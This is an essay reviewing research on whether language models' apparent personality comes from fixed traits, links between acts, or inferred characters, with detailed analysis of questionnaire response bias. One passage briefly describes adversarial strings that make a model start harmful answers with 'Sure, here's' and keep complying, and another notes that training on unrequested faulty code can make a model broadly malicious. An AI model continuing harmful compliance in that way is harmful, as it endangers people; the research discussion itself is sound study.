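Cause and effect are unusually easy to establish in a language model, because a researcher can generate many replies from one fixed context. In people, going to parties and talking to strangers may go together only because one trait causes both. In the model, the weights and the context are the same every time, so only the random draw of tokens decides whether a particular reply is warm or cold, and any difference in what follows is an effect of that reply. Shared causes become a problem again when a researcher pools conversations with different contexts. For example, a company's standing instruction to be cheerful will make both the first reply and the fifth one warmer. Within a single context, how the earlier reply affects later ones is still an open question.

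### A property of the weights, or links between acts

According to the fixed-trait account, related behaviors occur together because a stable property of the model's weights causes them all. This property corresponds to the latent trait in personality psychology. It would explain why a model is polite in many separate conversations, but not why its fifth reply in a conversation would depend on its first.

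A language model can have preferences that don't come from an earlier act in the conversation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message in which a user offers it two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. One task was among those the model most prefers, and the other, a harmful one, was among those it least prefers. The model completed the toss in favor of the preferred task 88 percent of the time and in favor of the harmful one 1 percent of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 variants, whereas the pretrained model underlying Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically stayed near 50 percent. The context contained no earlier act by the assistant, and the model was writing the user's words rather than the assistant's, so further training must have put the preference into the weights.

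The direct-link account applies the network theory to conversations. On this account, related behaviors occur together because each one in the context makes particular others more likely. The model could learn these links from its pretraining text. People who write that they slept badly often write a little later that they are tired, and a model that predicts their text well will have learned this regularity. It could learn thousands of such regularities, each about one pair of behaviors, without learning any broader grouping. In that case, a complaint about bad sleep would make tiredness more likely but might not make perfectionism more likely, even if people who sleep badly also tend to be perfectionists.

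### Inference about who is speaking

In the inferred-character account, earlier behavior is evidence about which character is speaking, and the inferred character shapes later behavior. If k runs over the possible characters, then

$$P(\text{next act}\mid \text{context})=\sum_k P(\text{next act}\mid k)\,P(k\mid \text{context}).$$

Suppose there are only two characters, equally likely at first, one of which acts warmly 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The first act is warm with probability 0.50. If it is warm, the odds in favor of the warm character become 4 to 1, and the probability that the second act is warm is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. A second and third warm act raise the probability of another to 0.76 and then 0.79, but it can never exceed 0.80. A cold act cancels the effect of one warm act. The first section described the same rise for an observer who learns that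 somebody likes parties, and a language model is in that observer's position with respect to its own earlier text.

Researchers first developed the idea of inference from context for tasks. In in-context learning, a model performs a task after seeing a few examples in its context, without any change to its weights. For example, given the sentences "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian," GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish." Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace this ability to the coherence of ordinary documents. A model can predict a short biography better if it infers early what sort of document it is, which they call a concept, because the biography keeps giving names, nationalities and occupations. Examples in a prompt also let the model infer a concept, even though normal documents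 don't string examples together that way.

Xie and colleagues proved that the probability of every wrong concept, relative to the right one, shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that each example provides more information about the concept than is lost through the unnatural transitions between examples. They also trained small models on artificial text with hidden concepts, and these models learned from examples in their context. Removing the hidden structure from the training text showed that this learning depended on it. However, the order of the examples affected accuracy, which would not happen if the models simply added up the evidence from each example.

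The formula for characters averages over all of them. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) describes an alternative in which the model uses only the most probable concept. In the two-character example, one warm act would then raise the probability that the next act is warm from 0.50 to 0.80, and behavior would change in jumps.

Shanahan and colleagues extended a similar idea from tasks to characters. They compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theater. At any point, the conversation so far is compatible with many characters, and each new line narrows the range. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, apply this to commercial assistants. They argue that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that further training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. They are unsure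 how complete this explanation is, and one of their own examples fits it poorly. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its notes, told the user it was incorrect, and then apologized and said it was correct. It is hard to think of a character who would do that. Their best guess is that the model was trying and failing to combine a knowledgeable character with a habit of answering "no" to such questions, but an explanation like this could reconcile the account with almost any odd behavior.

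Further training should also affect how easily one act shifts the inferred character. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretrained model as a mixture of speakers that the context can "bind" to one person. Many people match a short list of traits, so two runs that start from the same list can arrive at different people. If the runs then show conflicting new traits, the model has not made a mistake. A new trait lasts only if the text that expresses it stays in the context.

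Kang and colleagues argue that training a model as an assistant weakens the effect of earlier acts on later ones, since developers want one consistent voice whatever the context. They support this indirectly by comparing pretrained models of 7 to 24 billion parameters with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The pretrained models gave real people's next messages about the same probability as their own output, while the tuned versions gave people's messages a markedly lower probability. This suggests that the tuned versions cover a narrower range of speakers, but it does not show how much an earlier act changes a later one.

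The two-character example can be adapted to such a model by assuming that training has made the warm character 99 percent likely at the start. The probability of a warm act is then 0.79. One cold act in the context lowers it only to 0.78, but the second through fifth lower it to 0.72, 0.56, 0.37 and 0.25. The assistant's behavior would therefore change little at first and then quickly as cold acts accumulate.

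### What the curves show

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) reports an S-shaped effect of earlier answers on later ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The researchers filled the model's context with up to 128 exchanges in which the user asks whether a statement is something the model would say, and the answer is the one a certain kind of character would give. In the main tests, the characters were psychopathic, narcissistic, Machiavellian (manipulative) or one of two kinds of nihilist. The model then answered the same question about a new statement of the same kind. With a few earlier answers in the context, it mostly kept to its usual behavior. With more, its behavior changed rapidly to the character's and then leveled off.

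To describe the curves, Bigelow and colleagues used

$$\log\frac{P(\text{matching answer})}{P(\text{other answer})}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where N is the number of earlier answers, b is the starting tendency, γ is the effect of each answer, and α is a discount for repetition. With an α of 0.5, for instance, 4 earlier answers count as 2, and 100 count as 10. They added a term for direct changes to the model's internal activity and fitted the formula to part of the data. Its predictions for the remaining conditions correlated with the model's behavior at 0.98.

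That is a very good fit, and the design rules out the crudest kind of copying, because half of the statements called for "Yes" and half for "No," so repeating a favorite answer would have matched the character only half the time. But the fit is much weaker evidence for an inferred character specifically. The same formula describes direct links with diminishing returns if b is an Ising threshold and γ is a connection strength. The discount α does not follow from inference either. Independent pieces of evidence should add up, and Bigelow and colleagues introduced the discount because earlier work had found that they do not. They also got similar results on a task without a character, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the mood of financial sentences. And because the earlier answers and the new one always concerned the same outlook, the experiment could not show whether some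 pairs of behaviors have special links.

### When reinforcement and inference are the same process

Collecting more curves for repeated acts of one kind would not help much. The Pólya urn, an example from probability theory, shows why. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color. The probability of drawing red is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one red draw and 3/4 after two. Each red draw makes later red draws more likely, and only the added balls cause this.

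Now suppose that a machine picks a number p between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and keeps it hidden. From then on it shows red with probability p each time. Earlier results have no effect on later ones, but they are evidence about p. An observer who doesn't know p should expect red with probability 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one red and 3/4 after two. The match holds for every possible sequence. The urn gives red, red, blue with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The machine gives it with probability

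$$\int_0^1 p^2(1-p)\,dp=\frac{1}{12}.$$

Both also give 1/12 for blue, red, red. De Finetti's theorem explains why they agree. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if the order of its items never affects its probability. Under the theorem, any exchangeable sequence that can go on forever behaves as if something hidden had been chosen at the start and the items were independent given that choice. A model in which earlier acts affect later ones can therefore give the same probabilities as a model with a hidden trait, just as the Ising model and a latent trait model can for answers to a questionnaire.

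It also works in the other direction. In the example with two equally likely characters, let d be the number of warm acts so far minus the number of cold ones. The probability that the next act is warm is then

$$\frac{0.8\cdot 4^d+0.2}{4^d+1}.$$

Under the urn's rule, warm acts reinforce warm acts, without any reference to character. A model that followed this rule could be described as inferring a character or as reinforcing its own behavior, and no count of warm and cold acts could favor either description. Two long runs of the urn may also settle at different shares of red, one near 90 percent and the other near 30, although both began with the same two balls. Likewise, twenty long conversations with one model could look like conversations with twenty people who have different traits.

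The equivalence requires that order doesn't matter, which researchers can check. They can also check a related requirement, that a model's own output doesn't shift its predictions on average. With two equally likely characters, for example, the first act leaves the probability of a warm second act at 0.68 in half of the conversations and 0.32 in the other half, so the average is still 0.50. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this requirement in three experiments with simple artificial data, on models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The requirement held when the models had generated only a few items. When they generated more, their predictions drifted, and their uncertainty did not fall with more data as it should have. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian inference.

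That conclusion seems right for strict inference about one fixed source, at least for these now rather old models. A looser version is still possible. A model may infer roughly who is speaking while also favoring recent text, or it may allow for characters who change during the conversation, and either would make order matter. But a looser account is harder to refute, and the direct-link account can be adjusted in the same ways.

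### Why forcing an act does not separate them

With people, forcing an act would help show whether an earlier act affects a later one or both come from a trait, because forcing an act does not change the trait. Similarly, if a machine produces red with a fixed probability p, painting one result red does not change p, but adding a red ball to an urn by hand makes later red draws more likely. In a language model, however, a forced act counts as evidence of a trait just as a spontaneous one does, so forcing it does not separate the two explanations.

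Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the peculiarity with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns to predict recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model then has to choose a box without being told where the prize is. It picks one at random, conditions on this choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model would have to treat its own choice as an intervention that gives no information about the boxes. The error also disappears if the context states where the prize is, because the choice then adds no information.

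The prize is in one box or the other whatever the model writes, so opening the box can expose the error. But when only the conversation defines a character, no outside fact can show that the model is wrong about it. If the model infers from a forced warm reply that the speaker is warm, and its later replies are warm as a result, the conversation then does have a warm speaker and the inference has become true.

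Spread from a forced act to later behavior therefore counts against the fixed-trait account as a complete explanation, but both the direct-link and inferred-character accounts predict it. Marks and colleagues discuss strings of odd characters that get a model to begin its answer to a harmful request with words such as "Sure, here's," after which it tends to keep complying. They interpret this as an inference that a speaker who has begun to comply is probably compliant. But instructions usually follow those words no matter who writes them, so a direct link could also explain the continued compliance.

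### Copying and following instructions

Before accepting either account, researchers need to rule out two simpler explanations, one of which is copying. If a warm reply uses the user's first name and two exclamation marks, and the next reply repeats them, raters may call the second reply warm even though only some formatting has spread. Copying could count as a direct link from a behavior to itself, but this is not what network theorists mean by behaviors that sustain one another. The best control is to test a different behavior that needs different words.

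The other explanation is instruction-following. Developers train assistants to do what the user wants, and earlier replies can suggest what that is. If the user has accepted three curt replies without complaint, a fourth may be curt because the user seems to want curt replies. This is hard to distinguish from an inferred character because many sentences, such as "You are a kind teacher," both describe a character and tell the model how to behave. Models that have only been pretrained offer a partial check, since nobody has trained them to follow instructions. If they show the same spread, instruction-following is unlikely to be the main cause.

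Comparing requested acts with unrequested ones can also help to separate the explanations. According to Marks and colleagues, training a model on faulty code that the user did not request can make it malicious in general, but training it on the same code at the user's request does not. They reason that following an instruction reveals little about character. By the same reasoning, an insult that the user requested for a play should affect later replies less than an unprovoked one, whereas a model that merely copied would repeat either.

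### Tests that could separate the accounts

Moving an act to another speaker is an easy way to test whether it affects later acts through an inferred character. If it does, a warm sentence from the assistant's turn should have much less effect when it is moved to the user's turn or to a quotation from a stranger. Some effect may remain, because a friendly user suggests a friendly conversation.

It is more informative to measure the spread between many pairs of behaviors. With two equally likely characters, the rise in behavior B after behavior A is

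$$P(B\mid A)-P(B)=\left(P(\text{warm character}\mid A)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(P(B\mid \text{warm})-P(B\mid \text{cold})\right).$$

The first factor depends only on the earlier act, and the second only on the later one. In the example, a warm act makes the warm character 80 percent likely, so the first factor is 0.3. A behavior with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent in the two characters then rises by 18 points, and one with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent rises by 6. Any other first act that is equally good evidence of warmth must produce the same two rises. Direct links don't have this restriction. An apology might strongly affect reassurance but not humor, while a joke does the reverse. But the restriction weakens as the number of characters grows, just as a latent model with enough traits could fit any questionnaire. Pair-specific spread would therefore rule out inference among a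 few broad characters, but not among hundreds of narrow ones.

One way to test for screening off is to state the character in advance. If the context establishes that the speaker is the warm character from the example, the next act is warm with probability 0.80 whatever came before it. In practice, a word such as "warm" fits many speakers, and earlier acts still help distinguish between them, so those acts may have some effect even if the model infers a character. The test can also miss direct links between acts if the description alone makes warm replies nearly certain, because earlier acts then can't raise the probability much further. The description should therefore keep the probability of a warm reply near the middle of its range.

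A researcher can also remove the original cause, for example by deleting a standing instruction that produced ten warm replies but keeping the replies. The replies could sustain the warmth through direct links or by remaining evidence of a warm character, so this test mainly distinguishes these two explanations from a fixed trait. If the warmth continued after the researcher deleted the replies too, none of the accounts would explain it, because a model without stored notes would have no other record of the earlier conversation.

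The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work. A real model could combine several.

| Test | Fixed trait | Direct links | Inferred character | Plain copying | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related behaviors in separate conversations | Go together across models | No reason to go together | Go together if training has set a default character | No reason to go together | Go together only under the same instructions |
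| Same act by another speaker | No effect | Same effect, unless the link depends on the speaker | Much weaker effect | Same effect | Depends on whether it looks like a request |
| Act at the user's request | No effect | Same effect | Weaker effect | Same effect | Same or stronger effect |
| Which later behaviors change | None | Particular ones linked to the act | All that differ between the likely characters | Those that can reuse the wording or format | Those that the apparent request covers |
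| Character stated in advance | Earlier acts have no effect anyway | Earlier acts keep their effect | Earlier acts lose most or all of their effect | Earlier acts keep their effect | Earlier acts lose their effect if the description makes the user's wishes clear |
| Original cause deleted, resulting acts kept | Immediate return to the usual level | Continues in behaviors linked to the remaining acts | Continues in all the character's behaviors | Continues where the wording recurs | Continues only if the remaining acts still suggest a request |

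## What questionnaire answers given in separate conversations show

If a researcher gives a language model each questionnaire item in a separate conversation, no answer can directly influence another. If the model's ratings of "I like people" and "I like to go to parties" still correlate, the cause must be something the conversations share: the weights, the instructions in the prompt, the wording of the items or the format of the answers.

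For a given model and prompt, the probability of a whole set of answers is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid \text{model, prompt})=\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(x_j\mid \text{model, prompt}).$$

Answers given in separate conversations are locally independent, with the model and the prompt in place of the trait level θ. With human respondents, local independence is an assumption, and often a doubtful one, but here the design makes it true. This supports the latent-trait view less than it seems to, because a trait level is one number that affects every item, whereas a model has billions of weights, which could determine each answer separately.

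Asking each question in a separate conversation also limits which correlations a researcher can find. Suppose a researcher asks one model the party question 400 times and the people question 400 times, each time in a new conversation with the same instructions. Nothing links the 17th answer to one question with the 17th answer to the other, so the correlation is zero apart from chance. Correlations can appear only if the researcher compares different models or varies the prompt, for example by describing a different person each time. The researcher can still draw a personality network from such data, but none of its lines can represent an effect of one answer on another.

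### Agreeing with opposite statements

In 2023, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reported that language models often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted." Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from habits of this kind. They gave 56 models the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item questionnaire for the five-factor model, with one item per conversation. All 56 had further training as assistants. Ten were commercial products, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, and the rest were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers compared the models' answers with those that 20,993 people gave to the same items.

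The questionnaire mixes two kinds of items. Agreement with a forward-keyed item means more of the trait, as with "I worry about things" for neuroticism. Agreement with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool," means less of it. Meyer and colleagues describe the answer of respondent i to item j as

$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, θ is the trait level and ε is noise. The response bias, b, is a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the item is about. On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier with a trait level of 4 and no bias would answer 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool." A respondent with an average trait level of 3 and a bias of 1 would answer 4 to both.

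A trait therefore moves the two kinds of answers in opposite directions, while a bias moves them in the same direction. If the trait θ and the bias b are independent, the covariance between a respondent's average forward answer and average reverse answer is the variance of b minus the variance of θ. The correlation is negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in bias. For all five traits, the correlation among people had the opposite sign from the correlation among models.

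| Trait | Correlation across 56 models | Correlation across 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

If there are enough items for the noise to average out, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation in the table. For neuroticism, this share is 84 percent in models and 9 percent in people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81 to 90 percent in models and from 9 to 16 percent in people.

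Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Without them the correlations were lower, between 0.55 and 0.74, but still positive. Leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation hardly changed the correlations, so trouble with negation did not explain the result either. Larger open models were slightly less biased than small ones, but the difference was not significant for any trait. The commercial models were less biased, with a typical bias that matched people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large as people's on openness and extraversion. There were only ten commercial models, so it is hard to conclude more about them.

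Meyer and colleagues then added 24 measures of risk-taking, some questionnaires and some choices between gambles. A gamble can also be forward- or reverse-keyed, depending on whether the risky option is labeled A or B. Researchers usually take it as a good sign if the items of a scale correlate with one another after they have flipped the reverse-keyed answers. In the models, this consistency depended almost entirely on the proportion of reverse-keyed items. The average correlation between items was 0.61 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items and near zero on balanced scales. Across all 29 measures, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with consistency at −0.95 in the models, compared with −0.41 in people.

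Counting the pairs of items explains most of this. Suppose bias alone makes every pair of answers correlate at 0.6. If all ten items of a scale are forward-keyed, the average correlation is 0.6, and the scale looks excellent. If five are reverse-keyed, reversing their scores leaves 20 pairs at +0.6 and turns the other 25 to −0.6, so the average falls to about −0.07 even though the respondents are the same.

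### Why both readings suffer

A high extraversion score on a mostly forward-keyed questionnaire is weak evidence of a trait, because the model may only tend to choose high numbers. If so, a mostly reverse-keyed questionnaire would make the same model look introverted.

A network analysis of the same data would also be misleading. With the bias shares for neuroticism, and assuming that the noise in a single answer is as large as the trait and the bias combined, two items with the same keying would correlate at 0.50 in models after the researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers. Two items with opposite keying would correlate at −0.34, compared with +0.41 in people. A clustering method applied to the model data would therefore separate the forward-keyed items from the reverse-keyed ones, and a psychologist might conclude that worrying and losing one's cool inhibit each other.

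Meyer and colleagues found that the bias was stable within each model in both size and direction, particularly within one type of measure. It is thus an unobserved property of the model that causes many answers at once, as the latent-trait view requires. But it isn't a personality trait, because it acts on the numbers or labels regardless of what the items are about. It also isn't simply eagerness to please, since some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement.

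The 81 to 90 percent figure describes only why models differ from one another, so it doesn't reflect dispositions that all of them share. If developers train every assistant to be about equally friendly, friendliness will hardly vary between models, and even a small bias can account for most of the differences in their scores. Training of this sort does seem to narrow the range. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that models' scores on four of the five traits were generally higher than people's and closer together, and that the two groups overlapped most on extraversion. Changing the wording of the instructions also shifted some models' answers, though GPT-5.4's changed relatively little.

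*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) found still less variation in a larger group of 244 models from 49 families, with differences between models making up only 3 percent of the total variance in scores. Four of the five dimensions also collapsed into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, which counts against five separate traits however the researchers presented the items. Comparisons between pretrained models and their tuned versions suggested that tuning shifts scores toward what is socially desirable. That could produce the collapse, because people generally consider it better to be agreeable, conscientious, open and calm. Zierahn and colleagues had chosen the questionnaire by checking whether its items suit a language model. Items adapted for language models could pass, but the original human ones did not. Their companion paper, *LLMs Aren't Human*,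 found that models' test responses fully met none of six defining characteristics of personality.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) had earlier reached a similar conclusion using a different method, in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*. They gave the HEXACO-60 to 365 people and about 400 times each to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Factor analysis of the human answers produced groups of items that mostly made sense. For both models, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, roughly as the calculation above would predict. But they put all the items into a single prompt, so each answer could influence the ones after it. They had to do this to learn anything from repeated runs of one model, because separate conversations with a fixed prompt would have produced no correlations to analyze.

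Their study also shows that total scores can mislead. Scales for dark traits such as sadistic cruelty should correlate negatively with honesty-humility, and in people they did, at −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's total scores also correlated negatively, though more weakly. Those correlations alone could suggest that the questionnaires worked for GPT-4, but its answers to the individual items did not support that conclusion.

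### Models that imitate many people

Another way to get variation is to have one model answer in the role of many different people. When the prompt describes a real person, for instance by age, job and answers to earlier surveys, researchers call the result a digital twin. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) used such twins and estimated two quite different kinds of network.

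One kind of network is semantic. People and models received cue words, including 86 from a Big Five questionnaire, and replied with associated words. In the resulting graphs, each point is a word and each line shows how often one word led to another. Fewer than half of the words appeared in both the human and the model graphs, though the clusters overlapped more than expected by chance. These results have no direct bearing on personality networks because the lines show only word associations. A line between "party" and "friend", for example, does not mean that going to parties makes anyone friendlier.

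The other kind is psychometric. Its points are questionnaire items, and it is comparable to the graphs that Cramer and colleagues drew. Zhang and Ma asked whether the twins' items fell into the same clusters as people's, and whether each item was tied to its cluster as strongly as it was in people's answers. On one inventory, Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the five expected clusters whatever information it had about the person, while three other models did so only with some kinds of information. The strengths never fully matched. More than half of the items differed, and the twins' items were often tied more tightly to their clusters than people's were. On a second inventory, even the human answers did not form five clean clusters, and most comparisons worked only after Zhang and Ma removed some items.

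Gemma produced the five clusters from demographic information alone, which is probably the most informative result. A person's age and sex reveal little about whether they like parties, and even less about how liking parties relates to liking conversation. The model presumably relied on what it had learned about which items go together. The tighter clusters fit this explanation, because real people are less consistent than a general description of an extravert.

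A closer match would not have shown that a twin's answers sustain one another, because the description of the person is in the context for every item and is therefore a common cause of all the answers. A researcher who describes a shy person in the prompt will get low ratings for both parties and conversation, whether or not either rating is in the context when the model produces the other.

In *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans*, Ranjan and Odegaard (2025) studied how vividly people imagine things, such as a sunrise or the smell of fresh paint. They estimated graphs of partial correlations using personality researchers' methods. In one condition, language models rated each item without access to their other ratings. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to estimating a personality network from a language model's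 separate answers, although vividness of imagery is not personality in the usual sense.

In the answers of 2,743 people, the items formed clusters that often matched the questionnaires' own sections. For example, items about smell grouped together on the questionnaire that covers several senses. Most of the graphs for the six language models had a single cluster, and they typically matched the human clusters no better than chance. Giving the models their earlier ratings did not remove the difference. Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that people's clusters reflect memories built up through bodily experience, which training on text cannot reproduce.

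The prompts offer a simpler explanation. Each model answered as 200 invented people, each at five settings of imaginative ability. One setting gave no information about imagery, and the other four ranged from a complete inability to form mental images to images almost as vivid as real sight. These descriptions should raise or lower all the ratings together and so produce one large cluster, because nothing in them would make a person good at imagining smells but bad at imagining sounds. The result may therefore reflect how the simulated people differed more than what language models lack. The condition with separate ratings also shows that a method for estimating personality networks will group items that could not have influenced one another.

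### Correlations that come from word meaning

Cramer and colleagues describe logical dependencies between statements, such as the one between liking parties and liking people. These might seem to hold across separate conversations, because they come from the content of the statements.

A person who rates "I like to go to parties" can consult their own attitude to people. A model that rates each statement in a new conversation does so without access to its earlier answers, so any connection between two ratings has to come from its weights. The weights could contain a stable attitude to people, which would be a common cause of both ratings. Or they could contain only what the model has learned about the words, so that statements with similar meanings get similar answers. This second explanation requires neither a trait nor an effect of one answer on another.

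Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, show how much structure can come from word meaning. They gave language models personal stories and measured the probability the models assigned to each of 100 adjectives as a description of each story's writer. Five dimensions accounted for 74.3 percent of the variation in these probabilities, and they could match each dimension to a Big Five trait. "Energetic," "bashful" and "reserved," for instance, all counted heavily in the extraversion dimension.

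The model evaluated each adjective as the next word after the same story, so no adjective could have influenced another. Five trait-like dimensions can therefore appear without any links between answers. But the model was describing someone else, so the dimensions are not evidence about its own personality. They are also less surprising than they look, because GPT-4 had written the stories under instructions that specified the author's Big Five traits, so the authors differed in those five respects from the start.

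Without that help, word meaning may not yield five traits. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) took 2,818 adjectives that describe people, represented the meaning of each as a list of numbers, and sorted them into clusters. The clusters were organized mainly by how negative the words were, and they described online communities less well than a model built around the Big Five. This resembles the collapse that Zierahn and colleagues found, in which most of the traits merged into something like good versus bad. The two results may have the same origin, but nobody has shown that they do.

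The questionnaires may also be in the models' training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models have memorized the items of well-known inventories, can score them, and can choose answers that produce a given score. Most models showed signs of contamination. A model that recognizes two items as belonging to an extraversion scale could answer them consistently in separate conversations for that reason alone.

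Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that none of this is very strong when a model answers for itself. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" nearly contradict each other, so anything that tracks their meaning should easily answer them differently. Yet models that agreed more with the first kind of statement also tended to agree more with the second. If logical dependencies can't outweigh a preference for certain numbers in this case, they are unlikely to explain much about answers to items on parties and people.

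### What a common cause would look like

Separate conversations could still provide good evidence for a common cause. On a balanced questionnaire, models that agree more with the forward-keyed items would have to agree less with the reverse-keyed ones, as people do. This pattern should hold when the items are reworded or the answer format changes. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale for half of the items, which would separate bias from trait without requiring new statements. Questionnaire scores should also match behavior, so that a model with a high score for extraversion starts more small talk in conversations that never mention personality. The sample would also need many unrelated models, because versions of one model share much of their training and are hardly independent.

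Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, one item per request, and reduced each questionnaire to a single score. One component, a weighted sum of those scores, accounted for 47.1 percent of the differences between models, and the next accounted for only 12.0 percent. Models at one end of the first component more readily attributed feelings and bodily sensations to themselves, while those at the other end were more inclined to endorse socially desirable statements. The models disagreed less on many items when asked to answer as a typical human, and a score built from those items correlated at 0.86 with the component.

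A general tendency to agree may contribute to this component but can't fully explain it, because some items rose along it while others fell. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that companies produce it by training assistants to be agreeable and not to pass themselves off as human. They note that this explanation is complicated by large differences between models from the same company. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, when scores ranged from about −10 to 8. If there is a common cause, it concerns how a model presents itself, and it spans personality, empathy and emotion regulation instead of matching any one human trait. The component's meaning is still rather unclear, because ratings of what the items were about explained only 22 percent of the variation in how closely the items were tied to it.

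*Machine individuality* (2026) looked for dispositions without using a personality questionnaire. It compared models' ratings of words on qualities such as pleasantness and morality, and split the variance in those ratings into what the models had in common, each model's general lean toward high or low ratings, and each model's reactions to particular words. The reactions to particular words made up 4.8 to 34.0 percent of the variance, depending on the quality. Models therefore differ in ways that depend on content, which response bias can't explain. But these reactions don't yet amount to a trait, because a trait has to affect many behaviors at once.

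This evidence is all correlational. A stronger test would change the weights and then ask each item in a separate conversation. Suppose a developer trains a model only to be enthusiastic about parties. If a common trait has changed, ratings for talking to strangers and liking people should also rise, in proportion to how strongly each reflects the trait, and ratings for reverse-keyed items should fall. If the training has only created a preference for high numbers, ratings for reverse-keyed items should rise too. If word meaning is responsible, ratings should change most for statements that resemble the training text. If the direct-link account is right, the other ratings should change only once the enthusiasm for parties appears in the same conversation.

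## What changes when the whole questionnaire is answered in one conversation

When a language model answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation, its earlier answers can influence later ones. Comparing these answers with those given in separate conversations shows how much the context affects them, but not which part of the context is responsible. The effect could come from the earlier questions, the opinions the model expressed, or the letters it answered with, such as "(A)".

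### The same 120 items with and without history

*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on a 120-item five-factor personality questionnaire. For each item, the model chose one of five options, from (A) "very accurate" to (E) "very inaccurate." In one condition every item began a new conversation, and in the other all the earlier questions and answers stayed in the context. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash, Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Haiku, and three of Meta's Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

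The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a model gives the same answers when it retakes the questionnaire. Each model took it three times while they varied one thing: the wording of the options, their order, the instruction, the wording of the items, or the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The temperature was 0 (almost no randomness) in most runs, and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the temperature test.

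The simplest of their four measures is the percentage of items with the same score in all three runs. The second is the average distance between the scores. Sandhan and colleagues devised the other two, which compare the shapes of the runs. For one of these, they smooth each run's 120 scores, rescale them to a common average and spread, and fit a curve with a band of uncertainty around it. They then divide the width that all three bands share by the total width the bands cover. The other measure applies the same procedure to the five trait scores. Rescaling removes differences in overall level, so two runs would count as identical even if every score in one was a point higher. The trait version also gives fairly high scores to random answers. On a shorter questionnaire, they scored 59 out of 100, although only 5 percent of the items matched.

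The simple percentage is therefore the easiest to interpret. The table gives it for GPT-3.5-Turbo and as an average over the seven models.

| What varied between runs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, separate | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one conversation | All seven, separate | All seven, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 40.8% | 71.7% | 63.9% | 71.2% |
| Option wording | 11.7% | 70.0% | 45.0% | 62.6% |
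| Option order | 11.7% | 59.2% | 30.4% | 51.8% |
| Instruction | 25.8% | 20.8% | 35.1% | 41.2% |
| Item wording | 71.7% | 60.0% | 52.5% | 66.1% |

When the option wording changed, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores matched on only 14 of the 120 items in separate conversations, compared with 84 in one conversation. Across all models and five kinds of variation, including the conversation history increased the percentage of items with matching scores in 26 of 35 comparisons and reduced it in 8. Three of the reductions were for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model.

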